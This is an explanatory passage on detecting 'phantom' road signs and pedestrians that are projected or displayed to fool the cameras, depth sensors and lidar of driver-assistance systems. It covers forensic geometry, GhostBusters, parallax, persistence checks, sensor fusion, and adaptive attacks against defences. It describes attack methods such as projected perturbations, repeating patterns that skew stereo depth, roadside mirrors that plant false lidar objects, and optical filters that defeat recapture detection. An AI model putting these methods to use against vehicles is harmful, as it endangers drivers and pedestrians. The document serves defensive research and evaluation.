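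The detector missed about two of the 225 recaptured images. These showed high-end OLED screens from almost straight ahead, in surroundings about as bright as the screen. It wrongly flagged about four of the 225 originals, mainly ones with heavy motion blur or compression, or ones taken through glass. Sood and colleagues also list flickering lamps and shiny surfaces as causes of false alarms.

Several of these conditions are normal on the road, where a driver-assistance camera often films through a windscreen from a moving car. The test photographs were also taken from only 20 to 50 centimetres away, so the 99% is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a billboard.

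### Parallel lines and vanishing points

Investigators of edited photographs use geometric tests that need no information about the camera's sensor or the screen. One relies on the fact that parallel lines seem to meet in a photograph, as the rails of a straight track do. A line through the point (X, Y, Z) in the direction (a, b, c) consists of all the points (X + ta, Y + tb, Z + tc), where t is the position along the line. The camera records each point at

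u = F × (X + ta) / (Z + tc)

v = F × (Y + tb) / (Z + tc).

As t grows, X, Y and Z matter less, and the image approaches the point (Fa/c, Fb/c). This vanishing point depends only on the line's direction, so parallel lines share it. With a level camera, level lines have b = 0, so their vanishing points lie on the horizon.

To test a sign on a brick wall, an investigator would:

1. Extend the sign's top and bottom edges in the photograph until they meet.
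2. Do the same with two rows of bricks, which are parallel to those edges in reality.
3. Compare the two meeting points, which should coincide apart from small measurement errors.

If the wall recedes at 45 degrees, the lines along its rows of bricks, when extended, meet 960 pixels to the side of the image centre for the example camera. A sign photographed from straight ahead and pasted onto the wall has parallel top and bottom edges that don't converge on that point, which makes the edit obvious.

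Conotter, Boato and Farid (2010), in *Detecting photo manipulation on signs and billboards*, applied the geometry of perspective to text. All the letters on a flat sign go through the same homography, the mapping from a flat surface to the camera's image. Replacement text edited into a photograph can easily look convincing, but it is unlikely to fit that mapping precisely. In principle, an investigator could work out the homography from the sign's border, reverse it to get a view from straight ahead, and look for letters that still lean or change size.

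### Shadows and the light source

A lamp, a point on an object and that point's shadow lie on one straight line. A camera without lens distortion records straight lines as straight lines. In an authentic photograph, lines drawn from shadow points through the points that cast them therefore meet at the image of the lamp, as Farid explains in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*.

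The next table gives an invented example. The camera is 1.4 metres above the road, and a lamp 5 metres high stands 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. The scene also has two posts, each 1 metre high, and a pedestrian who may be a picture. Positions are in pixels, measured right and up from the image centre, so negative values mean left or below.

| Object | Top of object | Tip of its shadow |
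|---|---|---|
| First post | 0, −38 | −96, −179 |
| Second post | −160, −32 | −312, −134 |
| Pedestrian | 200, −20 | 260, −150 |

The test then takes three steps:

1. Draw a line from the tip of each post's shadow through the top of the post. The two lines meet at 144, 173, where the lamp is.
2. Draw the same line for the pedestrian.
3. Measure how far it passes from the lamp. Here it misses by 30 pixels, so the lamp did not cast that shadow.

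Sunlight works the same way because its rays are nearly parallel and so share a vanishing point. When the sun is behind the camera, the lines meet at the point opposite the sun, below the horizon.

Farid points out several limits of the shadow test. The investigator has to correct lens distortion first, then match each shadow point with the right point on the object, which is easiest at a sharp corner or tip. If the lines through these pairs of points are nearly parallel, a small error in one moves the meeting point a long way. The test is still useful because it is hard to get a shadow exactly right in editing software, which works in two dimensions, and because people are poor at judging shadows by eye.

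A similar test works for reflections. Lines joining each point on an object to its reflection in a flat mirror are parallel in the world, so they share a vanishing point in the photograph.

### What carries over to phantoms

A phantom is part of the scene the camera records, so a test for faulty perspective in the photograph may find nothing wrong. If a head-on photograph of a sign hangs as a poster on a receding wall, the camera's perspective makes the sign's top and bottom edges converge on the correct vanishing point. The letters on a digital billboard also fit a single homography. Conotter and colleagues' approach can therefore expose altered text in a photograph, but not a phantom sign shown squarely on a flat surface.

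A picture projected at an angle may still fail a stricter test, which checks whether a real sign of known shape could look that way to a calibrated camera. A homography has eight independent ratios, but six numbers describe the position and orientation of a flat, rigid sign, so the camera can record the sign in only some of the ways a homography allows. Projecting at an angle stretches the picture on the wall, so its image will usually not match a real sign in any position. The measurement has to be precise, because an error of one pixel is 3% of the width of a sign 30 pixels wide.

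Perspective inside the picture is often easier to test. If a billboard shows a car, the car's receding edges, when extended, meet at a fixed point on the billboard's surface, which matches the real scene only from certain camera positions. For example, if the billboard is 20 metres away and the horizon of the original photograph is 5 metres above the road, the car's level edges meet about 173 pixels above the real horizon in the image from a camera 1.4 metres above the road. A picture of a stop sign has no receding edges, so this test works better for pictured vehicles and buildings.

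Shadow tests also work when the projected or displayed picture includes its own shadow, because the light in the original photograph is unlikely to match the light in the street. If the picture has no shadow, these tests cannot be applied, but a standing figure that casts no shadow under a bright lamp is still suspicious. A missing shadow is not a useful cue on an overcast day, when real pedestrians do not cast clear shadows either.

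Reflections can show where a phantom really is. On a smooth, wet road, a real pedestrian's feet touch their reflection. If a phantom's feet are half a metre up a wall, the gap between them and their reflection is about a metre, measured in the plane of the wall.

The shading on a pictured person's face and body also comes from the light in the original photograph. Farid, in *Photo forensics from lighting environments*, describes a way to measure that light. The investigator fits a three-dimensional model to each face and calculates nine numbers, which describe the surrounding light as a mixture of nine basic patterns. The numbers should be similar for two people standing side by side. Fitting the models can take time and manual work, so the method is better suited to investigating a photograph afterwards than to warning a car.

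### GhostBusters

GhostBusters, the detector that Nassi and colleagues designed to reject phantom road signs, combines several cues automatically. It runs after an ordinary object detector has found a sign. Four small neural networks then examine different aspects of the image:

- The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out. It judges whether a sign would be plausible there.
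- The surface network receives a tight colour crop of the sign and looks for textures such as bricks or leaves.
- The light network receives the same crop with each pixel reduced to the highest of its red, green and blue values, so that only brightness remains.
- The depth network receives a map of how far and in which direction each part of the image moved between two video frames. Near objects shift more than distant ones as the car drives, so the map contains information about depth.

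A fifth network, the combiner, makes the final decision. It uses values from an inner layer of each of the other four networks instead of counting their votes. These values contain more information than a plain "real" or "phantom", which matters because at least one of the four networks disagreed with the others on 90% of the samples.

Nassi and colleagues used separate networks because a single network might rely almost entirely on the most obvious cue, such as brightness, and fail when that cue was missing. Together, the networks have about one million parameters and take 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a graphics card.

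The researchers used a dashboard camera to film real signs while driving around a city at night, then projections of 40 kinds of sign on nine surfaces. This gave 20,432 images for training and 5,108 for testing. They trained the context network on a separate set of 20,658 road images with blanked-out centres, only some of which had contained a sign.

On the test images, GhostBusters had a true-positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives. The following table, from the patent application, shows the true-positive rates of various combinations when none of them wrongly flags a real sign.

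| Networks used | Phantoms caught |
|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0.0% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% |
| Light and depth | 98.5% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |

The light network alone detected either 1.7% or 17% (a misprint leaves the figure unclear), so brightness was a weak cue by itself.

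The table doesn't reliably show how much each cue helps, because the real sign with the most suspicious score sets the threshold for each row. For example, adding the light network to the surface network reduced the rate from 79.6% to zero, which can happen if a single real sign scores higher than every phantom. The context network's contribution to the full system is also uncertain, because the difference between 99.3% and 99.4% is at most five images.

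For comparison, Nassi and colleagues trained a single network on the same task. They report that it caught 97.6% of the phantoms without false positives, but the patent application gives 90.6%, and one figure is probably a misprint. The single network therefore missed either 4 or 16 times as many phantoms as GhostBusters did.

The depth network needs two video frames, so only the context, light and surface networks work on a single image. On their project page, Nassi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for a model that uses these three cues. AUC is the chance that a random phantom gets a more suspicious score than a random real sign. The same cues catch only 66.7% of phantoms at zero false positives. Both results are possible because one odd-looking real sign barely affects the AUC but can greatly raise the threshold needed to avoid false positives.

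Adding GhostBusters to seven traffic-sign detectors reduced the average success rate of phantoms from about 90% to less than 1%, according to the researchers' results table. They also give the new rate as 0.01%, but that can't be exact for this test, because one image out of 5,108 is about 0.02%. A rate just below 1% is consistent with the 0.6% of phantoms GhostBusters missed.

These results are strong, but only for a narrow set of conditions. The researchers set the threshold on the test images, so new real signs could still cause false alarms. All the real signs came from night driving, and all the phantoms were projected signs. The test did not include pedestrians or the kind of digital billboard that had stopped the Tesla. A billboard is smooth and often stands where a sign might, which could weaken the surface and context cues.

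### Later detectors and vision-language models

A Japanese study, *マガイノクラシファイア*, describes MagainoClassifier, a detector for drones that follow people. An attacker could mislead such a drone by projecting an image of a person. In tests with different screens and projectors, the detector missed 1.2% of projections and wrongly flagged 2.6% of real objects. Its AUC of 0.996 is similar to GhostBusters', but the 2.6% false-positive rate is harder to accept in a system that has to avoid real people.

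Another option is to ask a general vision-language model whether an object is real. Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried this with faces in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection*. They asked 16 models, none specially trained for the task, to score each image from 0 to 1 according to whether it showed a real person or a fake such as a printed photograph or a screen.

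The best model had an average error rate of 31.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The error rate is the average of the share of fakes accepted and the share of real faces rejected. Results depended heavily on the set of photographs. One model, InternVL3-8B, had an error rate of 9.2% on one set and 47.3% on another.

The researchers also trained a small classifier on the probabilities that InternVL3-8B gave to different forms of "yes" and "no". This reduced the error rate to 16.2% on new images from the dataset it was trained on, but the rate on other datasets was 36.0%, slightly worse than with no training. The classifier had probably learned features of particular cameras and rooms as well as signs of a fake. Fine-tuning the models themselves worked better, and Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier detectors on unfamiliar datasets.

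The 16 models have at most 13 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best current ones, but stronger models also have trouble with some of the geometry. *CueClash* (Dan, November 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on computer-generated scenes. The models judged statements about how objects were arranged in space, and a simple shortcut based on the flat picture gave the right answer for exactly half the statements.

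At a low reasoning setting, the models' accuracy was 18 to 37 percentage points lower when the shortcut was wrong. The gap was 7 to 29 points after excluding two types of statement that were hard for other reasons. When the models received the objects' ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, they answered 99% to 100% correctly. They had trouble working out the layout from the picture, which is also the first step in checking an object's size against the horizon. A system might do better if separate software measured the geometry and gave the model the numbers.

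Software that estimates depth from a single photograph is not a safe source for those numbers, because it can report solid objects where there are only pictures. A phantom should appear as flat as its wall. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* that flat pictures fooled leading depth models across a collection of almost 3,000 scenes. They got better results by using a vision-language model's general knowledge to help choose between the single-photograph estimate and one from a pair of cameras.

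Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, attribute the error to what depth models learn from large image collections. A model that has learned which shapes usually go with a certain appearance can infer those shapes from a painted surface. They retrained Depth Anything V2 to report illusions as flat while keeping its estimates for the rest of the scene.

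## Cues from motion, timing and other sensors

A moving car's camera records the scene from a series of positions, which gives better evidence of depth than a single photograph does. Some cars also have a second camera, radar or lidar, and any car with a camera can check how an object behaves over time.

### Parallax

As a camera moves, near objects shift against distant ones in the image, an effect called parallax. Suppose a pedestrian stands 15 metres ahead of a car and 3 metres to the right of its path, with a wall 5 metres behind the pedestrian. A camera with a focal length of 960 pixels records the pedestrian 960 × 3 / 15 = 192 pixels to the right of the image centre. A mark on the wall, 20 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right, appears in the same place. The car then drives 5 metres forward.

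| | Position at the start | Position after 5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrian, 15 m away | 192 pixels | 288 pixels |
| Mark on the wall, 20 m away | 192 pixels | 256 pixels |
| Picture of a pedestrian on the wall | 192 pixels | 256 pixels |

The real pedestrian has moved 32 pixels away from the mark, while the picture has stayed on it. All points on a flat wall, including those in any picture on it, move between two frames according to a single homography. Software can calculate this homography from bricks or window frames and check whether the pedestrian follows it too.

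Most of the evidence comes from the gap between the pedestrian and the wall. A person's body also has depth, but in this example two points on it 30 centimetres apart in depth would shift relative to each other by only about 3 pixels.

Parallax is weakest straight ahead, where an obstacle matters most. If the pedestrian stood in the middle of the car's path, the edge of the body would shift against the wall by less than 3 pixels as the car travelled the same 5 metres.

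The rate at which an object grows in the image is more useful there. If its height in the image increases by a factor r while the car drives a distance d, a stationary object was originally at a distance of

d × r / (r − 1).

The real pedestrian appears to grow by a factor of 1.5 and the picture by 1.33, which gives the correct distances of 15 and 20 metres. The system can now calculate that the picture on the wall is 2.27 metres tall, the height needed to look like a 1.7-metre person 15 metres away. A life-size picture would pass this test, and a person walking towards or away from the car would distort the result.

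Parallax tests work poorly on flat objects such as road signs, because the points on a real sign move as one plane, just as those on a picture do. A real sign on a post shifts against the buildings behind it, but so does a billboard, and a real sign fixed to a wall moves with the wall. This probably explains why GhostBusters' optical-flow network detected only 15% of phantom signs by itself. Parallax works better for pictures of pedestrians and vehicles, including drawings on the road, whose apparent height changes as the car approaches.

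### Persistence checks

A system can also require an object to stay in view before acting on it, which would rule out the briefest phantoms. The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes a monitor by Kang and colleagues that flags objects that keep appearing and disappearing in successive frames. Another, by Chen and colleagues, checks how an object's label changes over time and whether its bounding box is a normal size for its position in the image.

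Waiting to check that an object persists delays the car's reaction to real objects. The Tesla in Nassi and colleagues' display-time experiment detected every phantom sign that lasted more than 416 milliseconds. In that time, a car travels about 3.3 metres at 18 mph and 13 metres at 70 mph. Suppose a real obstacle appears just far enough ahead for the car to stop by braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared. If the car waits 416 milliseconds before braking, it hits the obstacle at about 16 mph when it starts at 18 mph, and at about 32 mph when it starts at 70 mph.

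A check that requires consecutive detections would often take even longer, because detectors miss real objects in some frames. If a detector finds a pedestrian in 95% of frames and its misses are independent, the chance of ten detections in a row is only 60%. Requiring eight detections out of ten raises the chance of passing to 99%, but a phantom then needs to appear in only eight frames.

An attacker can also leave the picture up for longer, though this gives drivers and passers-by more time to notice it. The stop sign that appeared on a television for 500 milliseconds would have passed a 416-millisecond check.

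### Signs that cars remember

Some commercial cars keep a detected sign in memory long after it has disappeared from view. Wang, Xie and colleagues discovered this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) while testing stickers designed to hide signs from four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They tested the cars at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in bright sunshine. Only two of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and car worked, both on the same car's stop-sign recognition, but those two worked every time. The average success rate was 6.7%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers on these attacks, where the tests were mostly on academic models.

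To find out why, the researchers showed each stationary car a real sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot where the sign had been. All three cars that could read speed limits still displayed the limit after a minute, but only one of the two that could read stop signs retained the sign. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds, whereas the cars that retained a sign kept it until they had passed its position.

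This memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. It may help a fake sign, which needs to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability p at each of n independent moments, the chances of success are

pⁿ for hiding a sign and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for a fake one.

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five independent moments, it has a 3% chance of hiding a sign at all five and a 97% chance of making a fake sign register at least once. Consecutive frames are not independent, so the difference may be smaller in practice. When Wang and colleagues took the system's memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

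Success rates for projected perturbations have the same problem. In Lovisotto and colleagues' road test, the two object detectors missed the stop sign in more than 77% of frames. A car with this kind of memory might register the sign from just one of the remaining frames.

A brief phantom could be dangerous if it affects the car long after the image disappears. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues used real signs and printed stickers, and their shortest display lasted one second. They did not test whether a car would store a sign that appeared for only half a second.

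### The light source's own signature

Light from a screen or projector can differ from light reflected by paint in ways that people do not notice. For example, many LED displays flicker, and a rolling-shutter camera, which reads its sensor row by row, can record that flicker as bands in the image.

If a camera takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,080 rows and a screen flickers 240 times a second, the flicker produces bands that repeat every 225 rows. A sign 60 pixels tall covers only about a quarter of that distance, so the bands may be hard to recognise in one frame. Software could instead look for changes in the sign's brightness over several frames.

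A long exposure hides flicker by averaging over many cycles. For smooth flicker at frequency f and an exposure lasting T, the share of the flicker that remains is

|sin(πfT) / (πfT)|.

When light flickers 240 times a second, 91% of the flicker remains in an image taken with a 1-millisecond exposure, but only about 1% remains with a 33-millisecond exposure. Lovisotto and colleagues' camera used the longer exposure at 120 lux. Flicker is therefore likely to be the weakest cue in dim light, when projected phantoms are easiest to see. Real traffic lights and electronic speed-limit signs can also flicker, so flicker does not prove that a sign is fake.

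Many single-chip DLP projectors show red, green and blue in rapid sequence. A very short exposure could capture mostly one colour, whereas a painted sign in steady light would keep all its colours. This test also becomes difficult with long exposures, which blend the projected colours.

Liquid-crystal screens give off polarised light, whose waves vibrate mainly in one direction. A polarising filter on a camera, at an angle θ to that direction, ideally lets through cos²θ of the light, which is all of it at 0 degrees, half at 45 degrees and none at 90 degrees. A matte painted sign would look about equally bright at every filter angle. However, LED billboards do not normally emit polarised light, and rough walls remove most of the polarisation from projected light. Wet roads and windows can polarise reflected daylight, which could cause false alarms.

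Researchers have come closest to testing the flicker bands of these signatures. Zhu and colleagues studied the bands as a defect to remove from photographs of screens. Their work confirms that cameras record the bands, but not that the bands would reveal a phantom on a road. Sood and colleagues' detector for photographed screens relied mainly on traces other than flicker bands. Colour sequencing and polarisation are plausible cues for phantoms but appear to be untested on the road.

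### Depth from stereo, radar and lidar

A pair of cameras can measure parallax without moving. If the cameras are a distance b apart, the positions of a point at distance z in the two images differ by F × b / z pixels. With the same focal length F of 960 pixels and cameras 30 centimetres apart, the difference is 19.2 pixels for the pedestrian at 15 metres and 14.4 pixels for the wall at 20 metres. A picture of a pedestrian on the wall would also give a difference of 14.4 pixels.

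Radar and lidar measure distance with their own signals. A lidar pulse takes about 100 nanoseconds to travel to an object 15 metres away and back, and about 133 nanoseconds if the object is 20 metres away. Radar uses radio waves and can also measure how fast an object is approaching.

These sensors can show that there is nothing solid where a projected pedestrian seems to stand. They are less useful if the picture is on a screen in the road or on the back of a bus, because the screen or bus is solid.

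The Tesla Model X that braked for a projected pedestrian in 2020 had radar, but a car with a second sensor does not necessarily use it to overrule the camera. Radar echoes from people can be weak, and bridges and roadside signs produce many harmless ones, so a missing or unclear echo is poor evidence that the road is empty.

Suppose a camera misses 5% of real pedestrians and a radar misses 20%, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian misses 1% of them, while a car that requires both misses 24%. The first rule is much safer for pedestrians, but it lets a phantom trigger braking by fooling only the camera. The first rule also fits the cautious policy that Nassi and colleagues suspected Tesla of using.

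*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about disguised uncrewed boats, that an uncompromised sensor helps only if the system explicitly checks whether that sensor disagrees with the others. The system must then decide how to respond. Ignoring the camera whenever the radar detects nothing would bring back the 24% of missed pedestrians.

### Patterns and mirrors that mislead depth sensors

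An attacker can also target the depth measurement itself. Stereo software has to find the same point in both cameras' images, and a repeating pattern offers several equally good matches. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns),

where C measures how badly point x in one image matches a point d pixels away in the other, s is the spacing of the pattern, and n is any whole number.

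In the example above, the correct difference for an object 15 metres away is 19.2 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, differences of 27.2 and 11.2 pixels match almost as well, so the object could seem to be 10.6 or 25.7 metres away.

Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The pattern made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

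A repeating pattern does not always fool the software. In a test described in *DepthVanish*, a simple repeated patch gave an estimated distance of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres. The edges of a small patch may help the software find the right match, and some systems may use more of the surrounding image than others. The Florida team also developed defences by changing conventional algorithms to recognise repeating patterns and avoid the wrong match, and by modifying AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

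Stereo cameras use the same visible light as ordinary cameras, so projected patterns can mislead them too. Lidar does not depend on visible patterns, but mirrors can redirect its laser beams. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) explains how this creates a false object. A beam hits a roadside mirror, travels on to a real object, and returns by the same route. The lidar calculates the object's position as if the beam had travelled in a straight line. If the mirror is 10 metres away and the object is 8 metres from the mirror, the lidar reports something 18 metres away in the mirror's direction.

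The reflected object can even be the approaching car. Each measurement is a real echo of the lidar's own pulse, so defences that look for foreign laser signals do not detect the attack. A camera might not expose it either, since an ordinary mirror would show the camera the same reflected car.

The MirrorGuard software looks for large, flat surfaces that could be mirrors, then checks the lidar points that seem to lie behind them. A lidar beam cannot pass through a solid mirror, so those points must come from reflections. They tend to be dim because the light reflects off the mirror twice and loses energy each time. If a mirror reflects 40% of the light each time, 16% remains after two reflections.

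On nine recordings of real mirror attacks, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the false object's points, and 98.3% of all the points it removed were false. In a driving simulator, a car without the defence stopped for an object that was not there and was hit by the car behind. With the defence, neither happened in the tests of this attack.

The results cover flat, stationary mirrors, with real recordings at only about 8 km/h. Bouferroum and colleagues exclude curved or moving mirrors, attacks that hide objects, and the effects of weather. Like a persistence check, MirrorGuard needs time to gather evidence. It holds back points in the direction of a suspected mirror for about half a second, but passes on all others immediately.

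Two sensors can both work correctly and still observe different objects. Some systems detect photographs of screens by combining an ordinary camera with an infrared depth sensor. In *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) point out that these systems rest on the assumption that an attacker cannot separate a scene's image from its depth. They got past such systems with an optical filter that separates visible from infrared light, so the camera recorded a picture while the depth sensor measured a solid object, such as a cardboard model.

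Their proposed defence uses a dual-pixel sensor, which captures two slightly different views through opposite sides of one lens. Both views use the same visible light, so the filter cannot make them show different scenes. In their tests, it detected every photographed screen or print and rejected no genuine pictures. It would probably be much less useful on a road, because the two views are so close together. With views 5 millimetres apart, the shifts of the pedestrian and the wall in the stereo example would differ by only 0.08 pixels.

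### Checking an object's track against its label

A system can also check whether an object moves in a way that fits its label. Man, Muller and colleagues describe one such system, PercepGuard, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*. It examines an object's track, which is the sequence of boxes that a detector draws around the object. A neural network predicts the type of object from the position, height and width of each box in the track. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label.

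A pattern on the back of a lorry might make a detector label the lorry a pedestrian. If the "pedestrian" stays in the middle of the image while the car behind drives at 40 mph, the label is almost certainly wrong. Comparing the label with the object's motion in this way does not depend on how the attacker made the pattern, so it can work for printed, displayed and projected patterns.

On real driving videos, PercepGuard detected up to 99% of simulated attacks when the attacker did not know about it, and wrongly flagged at most 5% of unaltered objects. Detection fell to 85.6% when the attacker also tried to make the track fit the false label. In a driving simulator, PercepGuard detected 99% of this second type of attack when its network also received the car's speed and the car's speed relative to the object.

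Speed data seem particularly important against projectors. Man and colleagues simulated a powerful projector that could alter more than half of the image, which gave the attacker more control over the bounding boxes. PercepGuard detected 42% of these attacks on real driving videos without speed data and 97% on simulated videos with speed data. The two sets of videos differ, so the speed data may not account for the whole improvement.

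The researchers also drove behind a vehicle with a 40-inch monitor on its back, or projected images onto the vehicle from the following car. They used ordinary pictures of people and stop signs as well as computed patterns. PercepGuard, with speed data, caught 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses involved pictures of people shown while the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal walking speed.

PercepGuard can easily catch a picture of a stop sign on a moving vehicle, because stop signs do not normally travel along the road. The same picture on a roadside billboard would move through the camera's image much as a real sign does. A picture of a standing pedestrian on a wall could also produce a plausible track, so the 43 detections are little evidence that PercepGuard would catch stationary phantoms.

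*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses additional kinds of evidence. It estimates each object's size in three dimensions, examines the texture of small areas of its surface, and classifies its behaviour, such as turning or changing lanes. It also uses interactions between objects, such as one vehicle following another. A statistical model called a conditional random field combines this evidence across all the objects in the scene and picks the most likely labels, which PhySense compares with the detector's.

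Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on two real driving datasets and one from a simulator, using simulated patches and projected patterns. It detected more than 99% of the wrong labels and supplied the right label in about 98% of cases or more. It wrongly changed the labels of up to 5% of correctly identified objects, mostly by confusing cars with trucks. It took 0.037 seconds on average, much less than the persistence check above.

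They also removed each type of evidence in turn and retrained the system.

| Evidence removed | Wrong labels corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Interactions | 88.6% |
| Texture | 87.0% |
| Behaviour | 83.3% |
| Size | 70.2% |

Every type of evidence helped, and size helped most. When Yu and colleagues ran PercepGuard on their own data, it detected 95.9% of the attacks, close to its original result, but its false-positive rate was 23%. One reason was that the attacks did not work in every frame. This left gaps in the tracks, so some cyclists seemed to jump forward and PercepGuard mistook them for vehicles.

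Yu and colleagues also ran 8.6 hours of driving tests with a Tesla Model 3 and report that performance dropped slightly when other objects blocked the view. The tests included monitors and projected patterns, but the patterns were on real vehicles. PhySense labels each object as a bicycle, bus, pedestrian, car or truck. It has no label for a picture, so its results do not show whether it would reject a phantom pedestrian on a wall.

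Track checks are harder to fool when a separate sensor measures the motion. PercepGuard examines boxes drawn from the same camera images that the attacker has altered, so a pattern can change both the label and the track. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) designed a patterned umbrella that draws a tracking drone closer while keeping the apparent track consistent enough to evade such checks. *When appearance and motion disagree* instead compares a boat's camera label with motion measured by an independent sensor. To pass that check, the attacker has to make the boat itself move like the vessel it imitates.

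## Attackers who know the defence, and the cost of false alarms

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on images not designed to evade them. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the image to pass it, is a much harder test. Detectors also have to accept almost every real object, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a picture may hit them.

### How researchers test a defence

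*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified. If the defenders then change the defence, the attacker can change the attack in response. The paper also suggests trying many attacks and counting the best one for each image. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the other 50. Either attack alone leaves the model 50% accurate, but an attacker who picks the right one for each image reduces its accuracy to zero.

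Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten detection methods and described three kinds of attacker. The weakest does not know that a detector exists. The next knows what type it is but not its parameters, so this attacker builds a substitute detector and relies on transfer. The strongest knows everything and looks for an image that minimises a combined loss, such as

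loss for the model + c × loss for the detector,

where c sets how much weight the detector gets. *VIPA*'s projector attack already minimises a combined loss for three classifiers, and a detector is in effect one more classifier.

Developers often don't test their own defences rigorously enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so a standard set of attacks cannot replace attacks tailored to each defence.

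In 2026, studies were still finding defences that failed against attackers who planned for them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) covers AI agents that read web pages as images. Against an attacker who did not know the defence, JPEG compression kept accuracy at 40%, and adding random noise did about as well. Against an attacker who knew the defence, accuracy fell to 8% with compression and 12% with noise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examines purifiers, which use an image-generating model to clean up a picture before classification. Each purifier resisted ordinary attacks, but one simple adaptive attack, computed on a substitute purifier, worked against all of them. Both studies altered image files, which gives an attacker more control than a projector does.

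### What the attacker can and cannot control

Some detection cues depend on choices that the attacker makes, and others on the physical scene.

| Cue | What the attacker can choose | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and pattern | The input for every projected pixel | The surface's own colours |
| Timing | When the image appears and for how long | The time the car needs to detect it |
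| Brightness | The projector's output and the time of day | Ambient light, which the projector cannot remove |
| Texture and location | The surface | Few surfaces are both smooth and in a believable place |
| Flatness | An object that really is flat, such as a sign | A pictured pedestrian stays in the plane of the wall |

Attackers cannot get around a physical limit just by knowing about it. Even if they know that a car measures parallax, a pedestrian they project onto a wall will still have the same parallax as the wall. Meeting one constraint can also make another harder to meet. For example, a phantom dim enough to pass a brightness check may be too faint for the object detector to find.

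However, an attacker can avoid a detection cue by choosing a case where it does not apply. A sign shown on a roadside screen has a smooth surface, a believable location and the right shape, so a detector has to rely mainly on the light. When an attacker projects a perturbation onto a real object, the object's position, size and depth are all correct. A detector for phantoms may therefore be little use against patterns projected onto real signs.

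### SLAP against three defences

Lovisotto and colleagues tested their stop-sign projections against three defences on two traffic-sign recognisers, Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN. The first defence, SentiNet, looks for small areas with an unusually large influence on the label, as a sticker might have. It works in three steps:

1. Find the area of the image that most influences the classifier's answer.
2. Paste that area onto other images and count how many of their labels change.
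3. Paste a meaningless pattern of the same shape onto those images, to see how much of the effect comes from simply covering part of the picture.

A sticker that changes a stop sign's label will often change the labels of other pictures too. SLAP's pattern covers the whole sign, so SentiNet found no small area that did this, and the projections behaved much like ordinary signs in its tests. They got past SentiNet in 96% of the frames tested on average, and in 93% to 100% depending on the recogniser, the ambient light and the meaningless pattern. Lovisotto and colleagues had not designed the patterns to evade SentiNet, so it failed against even the weakest of Carlini and Wagner's three attackers.

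The second defence randomly resized and padded each image before classification. It barely reduced the attack's success in dim light and led to more misses in brighter light. At 600 lux, Gtsrb-CNN missed the stop sign in 51% of frames with the defence and 13% without it. SLAP computes its patterns to survive changes in size and position. The defence also made the recognisers less accurate in general, which probably explains the extra misses.

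Adversarial training, the third defence, worked much better. Lovisotto and colleagues retrained both recognisers on ordinary sign images and on versions altered by the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, none of which contained projections. The table shows the share of frames in which each recogniser missed the stop sign with the projection on it.

| Ambient light (lux) | Gtsrb-CNN, original | Gtsrb-CNN, retrained | Lisa-CNN, original | Lisa-CNN, retrained |
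|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100.0% | 20.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| 180 | 90.5% | 23.6% | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| 300 | 56.5% | 48.2% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| 440 | 56.3% | 40.2% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| 600 | 12.8% | 10.9% | 69.1% | 0.0% |

Retraining almost eliminated the attack on Lisa-CNN. On Gtsrb-CNN it cut the attack's success rate by 80 percentage points at 120 lux but by only 8 at 300 lux. Retraining also lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by 0.39 percentage points for Gtsrb-CNN and 0.35 for Lisa-CNN. Gtsrb-CNN's error rate on these signs rose from 1.53% to 1.92%, an increase of about a quarter.

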